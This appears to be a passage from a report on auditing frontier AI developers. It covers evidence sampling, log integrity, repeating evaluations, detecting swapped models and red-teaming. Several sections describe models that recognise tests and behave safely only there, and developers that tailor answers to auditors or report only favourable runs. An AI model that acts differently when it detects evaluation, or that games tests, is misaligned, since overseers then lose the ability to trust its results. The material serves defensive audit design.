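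French government inspectors found the evidence in March 2010, weeks after PIP had passed another TÜV Rheinland audit. A surgeon had complained about ruptured implants, and someone had anonymously sent the regulator photographs of empty containers at the plant. The inspectors gave five days' notice and saw nothing unusual on their first day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling PIP. They found six discarded containers, which the lead inspector estimated had held nearly nine tonnes of industrial silicone. In 2013, a court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

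A French government report later doubted that even an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a sophisticated fraud. The surprise visit in March 2010 is some evidence against that view, because it succeeded the day after an arranged visit had failed. But the inspectors knew what to look for from the photographs, and might otherwise have walked past a few empty containers.

European law at the time allowed certifiers to visit unannounced but did not require it. A TÜV Rheinland spokesman told Reuters that the company would have made such a visit only if there were very serious signs of trouble, and that nobody had carried out an unannounced check in Germany for 40 years. In 2017 the Court of Justice confirmed that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, but said they must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a device may not meet the requirements.

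The EU's Medical Device Regulation, also from 2017, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting them to cases with a specific cause, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) describes the proposal as a shift to more targeted oversight, in which unannounced audits are one way to match scrutiny to risk.

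Manufacturers reasonably complain about some routine checks. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that yearly sampling of technical documents created work without obvious safety gains. But surprise visits are valuable because they happen when nobody has reported a problem. Allowing them only after someone raises a specific suspicion would be close to TÜV Rheinland's old practice, and PIP hid its silicone for more than a decade before anyone raised one.

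### Drawing the sample

The example developer's auditor can prevent most of this preparation by freezing the records before drawing the sample, then revealing the sample as late as possible.

Before choosing which of the 200 changes to inspect, the auditor freezes the records by computing a digital fingerprint of each change's file. The auditor keeps only these 200 short codes and the files stay with the developer, so even an Illinois developer that forbids copying should accept this. If a file's fingerprint no longer matches when the auditor later opens it, someone has altered the file. The auditor records any file that doesn't exist at the freeze as missing, so nobody can quietly supply it later.

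A fingerprint can't show that a record was true when the auditor froze it, because staff could have written false minutes the week before. Freezing each month's records at the start of the next month gives staff much less time to falsify them, and makes it harder to write March's minutes knowing what happened in June. The developer can still correct honest errors if it keeps both versions.

The draw itself should be one that neither side can steer. A computer program that picks random items starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed and list always give the same sample. A developer that knew the seed could predict the sample. An auditor who chose the seed after seeing the list could try several until an easy sample came up. The two sides can prevent both problems in this order:

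1. The auditor picks a long random number, keeps it secret and gives the developer its fingerprint.
2. The developer hands over the final list of changes and a random number of its own.
3. The auditor combines the two numbers into the seed and draws the sample.
4. After examining the last item, the auditor reveals the secret number.

The developer can then check that the number matches the fingerprint and that the auditor followed the draw. The secret number has to be long, because the developer could find a four-digit number in seconds by computing the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities.

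Throughout the audit, the auditor should request items in small batches and expect to see them the same day. Requesting all 51 at once and allowing two weeks for delivery would give staff more time to prepare than PIP had. Some delays are innocent, for example when the only person who can open an archive is on holiday. The auditor should record each delay and its reason, then check whether the late files contain more deviations than the others.

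Auditors and developers need to agree on unannounced visits in advance, because the Illinois Act's audit clause does not mention them and the Act allows developers to impose security rules on auditors. A frontier developer has good reason to keep people it hasn't vetted away from its model weights. The contract can name the people who may visit, require the developer to vet them beforehand, and limit how long they can be kept waiting at the door. It can also allow surprise requests by video, such as asking an engineer to show the current monitoring settings within an hour.

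Interviews with executives and long demonstrations need appointments, so not every visit should be a surprise. If the developer refuses a visit the contract allows, the auditor should report the refusal, with its date and reason, as a scope limitation, meaning something the auditor needed to examine but could not. The auditor should also try again without warning.

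## Checking whether records reflect what happened

After an auditor draws a sample, the developer provides records for each item, and the auditor has to work out whether the recorded events took place. Records are evidence of genuine compliance only to the extent that a developer imitating compliance would fail to produce them. A signed policy is weak evidence on its own because a developer can sign one without following it.

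### What a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this principle. It is the chance of finding the evidence if compliance is genuine, divided by the chance of finding it if the developer is imitating. An auditor multiplies the odds of genuine compliance by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance if genuine ÷ chance if imitation)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor initially thinks genuine compliance and imitation are equally likely. If 99% of genuine developers and 95% of imitators have a policy document, finding one multiplies the odds of genuine compliance by only 1.04, which raises its probability from 50% to 51%. Suppose the auditor instead repeats one of the developer's tests and gets the reported result, which would happen in 95% of genuine cases and 20% of imitations. That multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises the probability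 from 50% to 83%.

A failed check can be much more informative than a passed one. Only 1% of genuine developers lack the policy, compared with 5% of imitators, so failing to find one lowers the probability that a developer is genuine from 50% to 17%. A failed repeat of the test lowers it to 6%. Checking for the policy is therefore worth a few minutes, even though finding it is very weak evidence that the developer is genuine.

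More weak evidence doesn't help much. Even if each policy document were independent evidence, it would take 38 of them to match one successful repeat. They aren't independent, because a company that writes one policy for show can write the others for show too. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Strong evidence can overlap too. A developer that ran its tests properly but skipped its committee reviews would pass every repeat of a test, so the auditor shouldn't multiply the odds by 4.75 each time.

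### From asking staff to repeating the work

In its glossary entry *assessment method*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three ways assessors obtain evidence: examining, interviewing and testing. The definition comes from SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security and privacy controls. Examining includes reading records and watching people work. NIST defines testing as running something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with what the assessor expected.

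These categories don't rank the evidence. The table puts six methods in rough order, from the easiest to imitate to the hardest.

| Method | NIST category | For one sampled release, the auditor might | How an imitation could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | Interview | Ask the committee's chair how the review went | The chair has rehearsed an answer |
| Reading documents | Examine | Read the minutes and the risk assessment | Someone wrote them afterwards |
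| Observing | Examine | Sit in on the next committee meeting | Members take more care while somebody watches |
| Tracing through independent systems | Examine | Compare the minutes with call records and computing logs | One administrator can edit all of them |
| Confirming with outsiders | Examine (closest fit) | Ask an outside laboratory what it tested, and when | The laboratory depends on the developer for work |
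| Reperformance | Test | Run the reported evaluation again | The developer supplies a different model |

The order broadly follows the PCAOB's general rules. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence only from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. Few of an AI developer's records ever existed on paper, so the auditor should open them in the system where staff created them instead of accepting exported files.

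Even a highly ranked method may not test the claim in question. If staff backdated a risk assessment but later ran its tests properly, an auditor who repeated the tests would get the same results. That would support the results but not the claim that the review took place before release. Auditors can cover such gaps by combining methods. For example, to check that an organisation makes its backups on schedule, an assessor who follows an older edition of NIST's guide can read the backup logs, interview the staff responsible and test the backup process.

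In auditing, confirmation means that an outside party writes directly to the auditor. A laboratory report that the developer forwards is weaker evidence, because someone could have edited it on the way. An amendment described in PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company passes on electronically. They can test whether the company modified the information, or test the company's controls over it. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An AI auditor should also find the laboratory's contact details independently, since a forger could supply a false address with the false report.

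### Copied and AI-written records

Two cases from American medical regulation show that well-presented documents can contain invalid data. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected all study data from Mid-Link, a Chinese laboratory that tests medical devices. The agency had compared reports across studies and found identical or nearly identical results from different dates (FDA, 2025). In some studies, different groups of guinea pigs had exactly the same set of body weights. The FDA concluded that Mid-Link had copied results or created false or otherwise invalid data. As with the Delve reports, the problem came to light only when someone compared documents. Mid-Link said it was investigating and that an independent third party would verify the results, but the FDA found that the laboratory had not fully answered any of the agency's five questions.

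The other case, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is a warning letter to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The owner told inspectors that AI agents had created the company's product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents properly. The company had also never carried out process validation, the legally required work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner said the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Nothing in the letter suggests forgery, but nobody at the company understood the documents well enough to notice what was missing.

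AI weakens document review by making specific, coherent text easy to produce. Suppose a detailed risk assessment used to appear in 90% of genuine cases but only 45% of imitations, because writing one took a specialist several days. Finding one then doubled the odds that compliance was genuine. If AI raises the share of imitations that include one to 85%, finding one multiplies those odds by only 1.06.

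Invoices and receipts have the same problem. The share of AI-generated fakes among the fraudulent expense documents that the software company AppZen flagged rose from 0% in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. These figures cover only the fakes AppZen caught and don't measure how often people forge receipts. AppZen's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain an extremely small share of all receipts. Still, an auditor using a laboratory's invoice as outside evidence should get it directly from the laboratory.

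The auditor should check whether a person reviewed the record and whether its facts match other systems. Trying to detect AI-written text is not useful, because staff at an AI company will use AI to draft many genuine records.

### Following one release from start to finish

Suppose the example developer's auditor samples a change that gave a public model new software tools. According to the minutes, four of the committee's five members met on 12 May and approved the change. The agreed definition required at least three members to review that version of the model before anyone outside the team that built it could use it.

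The auditor starts with the risk assessment's draft history, which shows that four people edited it over two weeks and finished on 11 May. On 6 May, one of them replaced "no significant risk" with a paragraph about a hacking test that had gone badly. People who write a record for show rarely invent such corrections. If the whole text had been pasted in at once on 20 May, the auditor would ask for the original file, since some teams draft elsewhere. The model's digital fingerprint in the assessment matches the one in the access log, so the committee reviewed the version that customers received.

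Auditors next compare the timestamps, after converting them to the same time zone. The committee approved the change at 16:00 on 12 May, and the first outside use was on 14 May. If the access log used Coordinated Universal Time, an entry at 22:30 on 12 May would look later than the approval but would actually be half an hour earlier, because it was 15:30 in California.

The video-call provider's records show that three members stayed for the full 50 minutes and the fourth left after six. The committee still had enough members, so this is not a deviation, but the minutes overstate attendance. The auditor should check attendance at other meetings, because counting members who left early as present would hide a deviation whenever only three members joined and one left early.

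The minutes contain only the phrase "concerns discussed". In the meeting's chat, one member had objected that the hacking test used an old version of the new tools. The committee made its approval conditional on a new test. A task ticket from that afternoon assigns the work to an engineer, and the computing logs show a six-hour run on 13 May. The chair received the results that evening, a day before the release. If the test had finished on 16 May, the developer would have released the model before meeting the committee's condition. The auditor should define such a release as a deviation in advance.

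In the last step, the auditor checks whether the committee delayed or refused any of the 200 changes. If a working committee would delay or refuse 3% of changes, the chance that it would approve all 200 without delay is about 0.2%. If it would delay or refuse only 1%, the chance is 13%. A working committee may also approve every change because teams withdraw weak proposals before it meets, in which case there should be abandoned drafts. Where the committee did refuse a change, the auditor checks the access log to see whether anyone used the model anyway.

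This trail is hard to fake if different people control the document system, the call records, the chat, the task tickets and the computing logs. If one administrator on the safety team can edit everything except the call records, the auditor has only two independent sources.

Each trace might take a day, so the auditor may have time to trace only ten of the 51 sampled changes. If 20 of the 200 sets of minutes described meetings that never happened, ten traces chosen at random would have a 66% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should report the number of traces separately from the number of files read, because the sample of 51 is much less likely to reveal forged minutes than missing ones.

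### Logs that reveal tampering

Tracing depends on unaltered logs. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs of the main events in an AI system's life, backed by spot audits and independent checks of work chosen by lottery.

In a common log design, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits the entry for 12 May, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. To hide the edit, they must recompute every later entry, which a computer can do in seconds. The log therefore reveals edits by the developer only if an outsider already holds a recent fingerprint. If the developer sends its auditor the latest fingerprint every day, staff can rewrite at most a day's entries without creating a mismatch.

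Even a perfectly preserved log can mislead in several ways:

- Staff may enter something false at the time.
- An engineer may run a model on a machine that isn't connected to the log, or switch logging off for an hour.
- A developer may keep two logs and show the auditor the cleaner one.
- A wrong clock may make a late review look early.

The auditor can detect some of these failures. If the system writes an entry every minute even when nothing happens, an hour without entries shows that logging stopped. The auditor can ask an engineer to run a harmless job, then look for it in the log. To detect a second log, the auditor can compare the fingerprints it received with those sent to another recipient, such as a regulator.

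### Repeating the developer's evaluations

The strongest check on a reported test result is to run the test again. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for frontier developers, says that assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. An auditor should also repeat a few others chosen at random.

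To repeat a test properly, the auditor needs the same model version, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and the settings, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, also includes the languages tested and separate results for each prompting method. The auditor should ask for the original answers too, because rescoring them can reveal a scoring error without rerunning the test.

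Public reports rarely contain enough detail to reproduce a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 202 omitted the temperature, the maximum length or both. Outside organisations had reported 186 of the 213, so most of these omissions were not OpenAI's. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. An auditor whose result differs from the developer's should therefore compare settings before suspecting a false report.

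Even with confidential access, an auditor may not be able to repeat a test exactly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a near-identical model and full documentation are often hard to obtain, that thorough replication is expensive, and that models vary from run to run. It also reports that replication often uncovers mistakes in the original test, biased scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. The audit contract should require the developer to keep every assessed version, because nobody can repeat a test on a deleted model.

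Independent replication is still uncommon. In a pilot, Navaie found none in ten alignment papers, although with so few papers the true share could be as high as 28%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for replication because its framework didn't mention outsiders repeating or conducting evaluations. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and independent bodies evaluated the model. Yet according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), key parts of the risk report remained redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Developers have a reasonable motive for some of this secrecy, since prompts that reveal a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it, but an auditor bound by confidentiality can repeat tests that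 the public should not see.

### Finding the results that nobody reported

A developer can mislead with real results by running a test several times and reporting only the most favorable one. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes at least 20% of 200 hacking tasks, and the developer reports 18% when the model's true chance of completing each task is 23%. A single run would score 18% or lower about 5% of the time. If staff ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest score, they would report 18% or lower about 40% of the time.

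The auditor could run the test five times, making 1,000 attempts in all. If the model succeeded in 230 of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the true rate is above 20%. This alone wouldn't show that the developer misreported its result, because chance variation in a single run could explain the discrepancy.

Every run uses computing time, so the computing logs can help settle that. If the logs show ten runs and the report includes only one, the auditor needs an explanation for the other nine. There may be a good one, such as that they crashed. The auditor should ask for the output of all ten and check whether the runs said to have crashed really stopped early or finished with scores above 20%.

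A report can also omit whole tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor can compare the final report with the test plan written before the evaluation and with the report for the previous model. Navaie proposes that researchers register their plans in advance and report null and negative results, which would make these comparisons much easier. Several results just below a threshold are another reason to ask how many runs there were.

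### Separate interviews and protected channels

Staff know things that logs don't record, such as whether a committee member felt free to object. The PCAOB does not accept staff interviews alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Interviews are mainly useful for leading the auditor to other evidence, a purpose NIST includes in its definition of the method.

The auditor should interview the committee's members separately, without a manager or company lawyer present. The auditor could ask each member who objected at the 12 May review, why, and what happened next. Honest people will remember some details differently, so three accounts in nearly the same words would suggest rehearsal. If none of the three can recall any discussion of a hacking test, that would cast doubt on the minutes. The best follow-up is to ask where the auditor can see what they describe.

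Staff may still withhold information from a reviewer. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists several possible reasons: fear of retaliation, a belief that speaking up will change nothing, high pay, a culture of silence and worries about breaking confidentiality agreements. It also cites research finding that groups may act dishonestly when they share a reward. At an AI developer, a successful launch could be such a reward for everyone who owns shares. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous reporting, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell a reviewer.

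It is hard to keep a source anonymous when only four people knew about a skipped review. The auditor can protect the source by asking 20 people the same questions, including many who could not have known the review was skipped. A reporting channel should go directly to the auditor and work from a personal device, because an employer may monitor its own computers. It should also let the auditor send questions back without learning the source's name.

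A lack of staff reports is only modest evidence of compliance. Suppose ten people know that the committee skipped a review, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 60%. If a compliant developer would never attract a report, receiving none multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.7. If staff don't know the reporting channel exists, the lack of reports provides no evidence of compliance.

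A report can also be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat it as a lead and look for something to check. The anonymous photographs of PIP's empty silicone containers were valuable because inspectors could go to the factory and find the containers. An engineer's message that "the May review never happened" is much more useful if it includes a meeting time, a model version or a file name. Requesting only that file would reveal to the developer what the source had reported, so the auditor should request it as part of a larger batch.

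## Checking deployed models and safeguards

Records can show that staff assessed a model and approved its release. But claims such as "our model refuses to help with biological weapons" or "a filter checks every answer" are about behaviour, so an auditor has to test them on the model itself. The auditor first has to confirm that the model under test is the one users get, with the same filters and settings.

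### Is it the same model?

An auditor inside the company can compare the digital fingerprint and settings of the tested model with those of the live service, but the comparison relies on systems the developer controls. The auditor should therefore also test the live service through an ordinary customer account.

Some sellers swap the model they advertise for a different one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints (addresses where a service answers requests for a named model) run by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, the resellers' version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, against 84% for the official one. Frontier developers have more to lose than these resellers, but a developer could still give its auditor a more cautious version than its customers get, perhaps by accident.

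*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for comparing two endpoints. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to both, collects about ten answers to each prompt, and counts how often pairs of answers have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If both endpoints run the same model with the same settings, answers from different endpoints should match about as often as answers from the same one. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the match rates to find out how large a gap chance could produce.

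With a 5% false alarm rate, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked version of a model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the originals. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, and the cause could be a cheaper model or just an unusual setting. It is useful to auditors mainly because it needs only text, so they can compare the endpoint the developer supplied for the audit with the one customers use.

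The test is much weaker if only some answers come from a substitute. When Cai, Shi and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed version of the model (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025), the test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it flagged the genuine model. They also point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one.

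*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) handles partial substitution better. The tester runs the claimed model separately and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest differences in settings tend to raise or lower the surprise of all the answers together, while a substitute produces individual answers that stand out. The method therefore corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that are still very surprising. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

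The table gives detection rates when a substitute secretly answered 10% of requests for a model called Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, hosted by an outside company | Short | 33% | 62% |
| Previous version, hosted by an outside company | Long | 69% | 93% |
| Previous version, hosted by its own developer | Short | 42% | 71% |
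| Previous version, hosted by its own developer | Long | 0% | 0% |
| Another company's model | Short | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most worrying for a compliance audit, because a developer that switches models will probably switch between closely related ones. Even when the previous version gave a quarter of the long answers, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which a frontier developer will rarely hand over, so the scoring would have to run on the developer's own machines.

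An auditor who tests 12 honest endpoints, each with a 6.9% false alarm rate, has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should retest any flagged endpoint with new prompts before asking the developer for an explanation.

Filters need their own comparison, because a test on everyday prompts may never trigger them. The auditor can take 500 prompts that the filter should block and send them through both the audit endpoint and an ordinary account. If the filter blocks 475 on the audit endpoint and 450 on the ordinary account, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about three times in 1,000.

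### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read or change through software. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing it, using a key that the operator cannot extract. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware for audits in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer submits the encrypted model and the auditor submits encrypted test questions, so neither sees what the other sent. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement tying the result to the fingerprints of the model and the questions. When customers later use the service, the hardware loads only the audited model and signs a statement linking each answer to it. This identifies the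 model far more reliably than comparing text.

The method is not yet ready for the largest models. Running a small, compressed model on Schnabl and colleagues' prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 word fragments, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics chip. Secure graphics chips should be far cheaper, and Cai and colleagues measured an output loss of under 3% on one chip under heavy load. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this secure mode did not yet work across several graphics chips, and large models need more than one.

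According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), none of four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered hardware-verified answers through its API in September 2026. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. That is plausible for small models, but for large ones the limit on multiple chips is probably part of the reason.

Even a perfect signature proves only that a particular program produced a particular answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a named safety filter ran before each answer. The system detected every attempt to tamper with the filter, the answer or the proof. But one of the filters used with it caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test data. A customer could therefore receive an unsafe answer with a valid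 proof, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

It is also unclear how well the hardware resists its owner. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to protect against physical attacks, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that secure hardware is not designed to withstand someone with physical access, which a developer has if it runs its own data centre. The auditor should find out who has physical access to the machines, and use ordinary accounts to check that customers' answers come from those machines.

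### Random prompts and ordinary use

Once the auditor knows which model is answering, they can estimate how often it fails from a random sample of prompts. If about 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the formula for clean samples gives a failure rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers 10 million prompts a day could still fail on 10,000 of them.

The bound covers only the kind of items sampled, so prompts from a public benchmark give a result only about that benchmark. To learn about real use, the auditor should sample at random from the service's logs, after the developer has removed personal details. Sampling whole conversations is better than sampling single messages, because some failures occur only after a long exchange.

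Rare but dangerous requests need a separate sample. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of containing one. A clean result would then show only that the model safely handles ordinary requests, such as those about recipes and homework.

### Searching for an attacker's prompt

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, even one that would almost never appear in ordinary use, and can then reuse or share it. *The AI Safety Illusion* says that real attackers conceal their aims, word their requests carefully and write in ways that everyday users don't. Neither a random sample of logs nor a list of openly harmful questions represents their prompts well, so the auditor needs skilled people to search for weaknesses.

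If the searchers find a prompt that defeats the safeguards, the developer can no longer claim that none exists. If they find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a weakness if there was one. With a random sample, the auditor can state 95% confidence because they know each prompt's chance of selection.

A failed search is much stronger evidence that no serious weakness exists if the searchers were likely to find one. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious weakness exists. A failed search lowers that probability to 9% if the searchers would find an existing weakness 90% of the time, but only to 41% if they would find it 30% of the time.

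Five testers working for two weeks put in about 400 hours, while 10,000 members of the public trying for an hour each put in 10,000 hours. The audit report should therefore state how many people tested the system, for how long, with what access and with which kinds of attack. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that such tests cover only known threat patterns and can't show that the model being served is the expected one.

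### The Volkswagen case

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed laboratory emissions tests but polluted heavily on the road. In these tests, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on real roads with portable equipment. The council expected the American cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

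Two Volkswagen models, a Jetta and a Passat, met the limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested on the road with the same kind of equipment mostly stayed within the limit. This made it hard to blame the Volkswagen results on faulty instruments or to claim that no diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

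The engineers published their results in May 2014, and regulators asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, software in the cars recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full emissions controls only during the test. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

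The engineers noticed the problem because they measured the same pollutant under conditions Volkswagen had not prepared for. More laboratory tests would have missed it, since the cars would have passed every one. An AI auditor can similarly compare test results with a sample of live conversations. Suppose the model fails none of 3,000 test prompts but 12 of 3,000 live ones. If the true failure rates were equal, the chance that all 12 failures would fall in the live group is about 1 in 4,000. The auditor would then have to find out whether the live prompts were harder.

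### Models that recognise a test

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a model may pick it up in training without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that the best model studied could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. Newer models may well be better at it. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, so auditors can't tell from these results how much to discount a clean test.

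A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the auditor initially thinks the two equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 83%. If the unsafe model recognises half the tests and always passes those, its overall pass rate rises to 60%, and a pass raises the probability of safety to only 61%. A failure is still strong evidence that the model is unsafe.

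Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a mathematical lower limit on the error when a model behaves unsafely in situations that are rare in tests but common in use. The model need not recognise tests for this to happen. In one of Srivastava's examples, testers hardly ever try a self-driving car in snow, and a customer lives where it always snows. If testers draw m cases at random, the average error in the estimated failure rate is, in the worst case, at least

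(d × L ÷ 4) × (1 − e)^m

Here e is how often the situation comes up in tests, d is how often it comes up in use, and L is how much more often the model fails in it than elsewhere. Suppose the situation makes up one test case in 10,000 but a fifth of real use, and the model always fails in it and never elsewhere. After 1,000 test cases, the limit is 4.5 percentage points, whatever method the auditor uses to analyse the results. The auditor would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the situation at least once.

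The auditor should limit each conclusion to what the evidence covers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends tying each claim to the level its evidence comes from, such as the bare model. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops holding. Under that rule, a finding about refusals that assumed a particular filter would expire when the developer changed that filter.

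### When the developer can adapt its answers

A developer that knows which questions come from the auditor can answer them differently from other users' questions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if the auditor has access to only one interface, and the developer knows the questions and the pass mark, the auditor can't detect any manipulation that meets the mark. The developer answers honestly if its real model would pass, and otherwise uses the answers of a model that would. Passing the audit therefore shows only that the answers given through that interface met the mark, and the model that users get may still fail it.

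The company may need to change very few answers. Suppose an audit allows at most ten failures in 1,000 prompts, and the real model would fail 15. Altering five answers is enough to pass. One defence is to check some of the answers against another source, such as the public service. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the chance of catching the company as

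1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

where the company alters m of n answers, the auditor secretly checks k of them, and q is the chance that checking an altered answer exposes it. With 60 checks and q at 90%, the auditor would catch the five altered answers only 24% of the time. The paper's own remedy is a protocol that hides the audit questions from the company, so that it can't tailor its answers to them.

Companies can also change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company that must keep the same answers to the audited questions but may change all the others. They measure the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision. However the auditor chooses the questions, the company can widen this gap by at least

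(N − B) ÷ s

where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, B is the number the auditor examined, and s is the size of the larger group. Take a hiring model that accepts half of each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. The company could widen the gap by rejecting the 500 it had accepted from one group and accepting the 500 it had rejected from the other, so N is 1,000. After an audit of 200 decisions, it could still create a gap of 80 percentage points. After 600, it could create one of 40.

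The bound assumes a company that can change any answer without affecting the others. Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps than the theory allows in their experiments with ordinary models. They also cite an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no way of choosing questions beats choosing them at random. As a precaution, auditors can ask new questions through ordinary accounts after the audit, since the developer can't have prepared for those.

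Basing each question on the earlier answers doesn't necessarily help either. Srivastava considers a case where unsafe behaviour is hidden at random among all possible prompts. If it affects one prompt in a million, an auditor who asks 10,000 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding it, whatever the strategy. Real weaknesses are rarely scattered at random, so skilled searchers should do better.

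Access to the model's internals can help. Suppose the auditor has prompts from real use and a detector that reads the model's internal state and is right 90% of the time, both when the dangerous condition is present and when it is absent. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples are then enough to estimate the real failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Building such a detector may be the hardest part, but this result is still a strong argument for giving auditors more than query access.

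### The Safety Washing Index

The Safety Washing Index, a scoring guide for auditors proposed in 2026, is meant to measure how far tests overstate a model's safety. Its name is adapted from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are. *Safety Washing*, the paper that introduces the index, describes five ways a model can appear safer on benchmarks than it is in use, and combines them into a set of criteria. It also distinguishes a lasting disconnect between test scores and behaviour from the ordinary case in which users' prompts differ from the test's.

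That distinction is useful because adding more varied prompts may fix the second problem but not the first. The paper supports each of the five mechanisms with other researchers' previously published results. Those results are evidence that the mechanisms occur, but they don't show that a model with a worse score will cause more harm, or that two auditors would give the same model the same score.

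Ansari had a second person rate seven of the twenty governance mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, and the two raters agreed exactly on five. Researchers could repeat this exercise with the index, on a larger set of models, to see whether its scores depend on who assigns them. They could then check whether models with worse scores have larger gaps between their failure rates in tests and in live use.

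Until someone does this, an auditor can use the index as a checklist but shouldn't set a pass mark. A single score could also hide a serious problem. If an auditor rated a model from 0 to 10 on five criteria, four scores of 9 and one of 1 would average 7.4, even if the 1 meant that the model behaved safely only in tests.

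## What assessors miss, and how to correct for it

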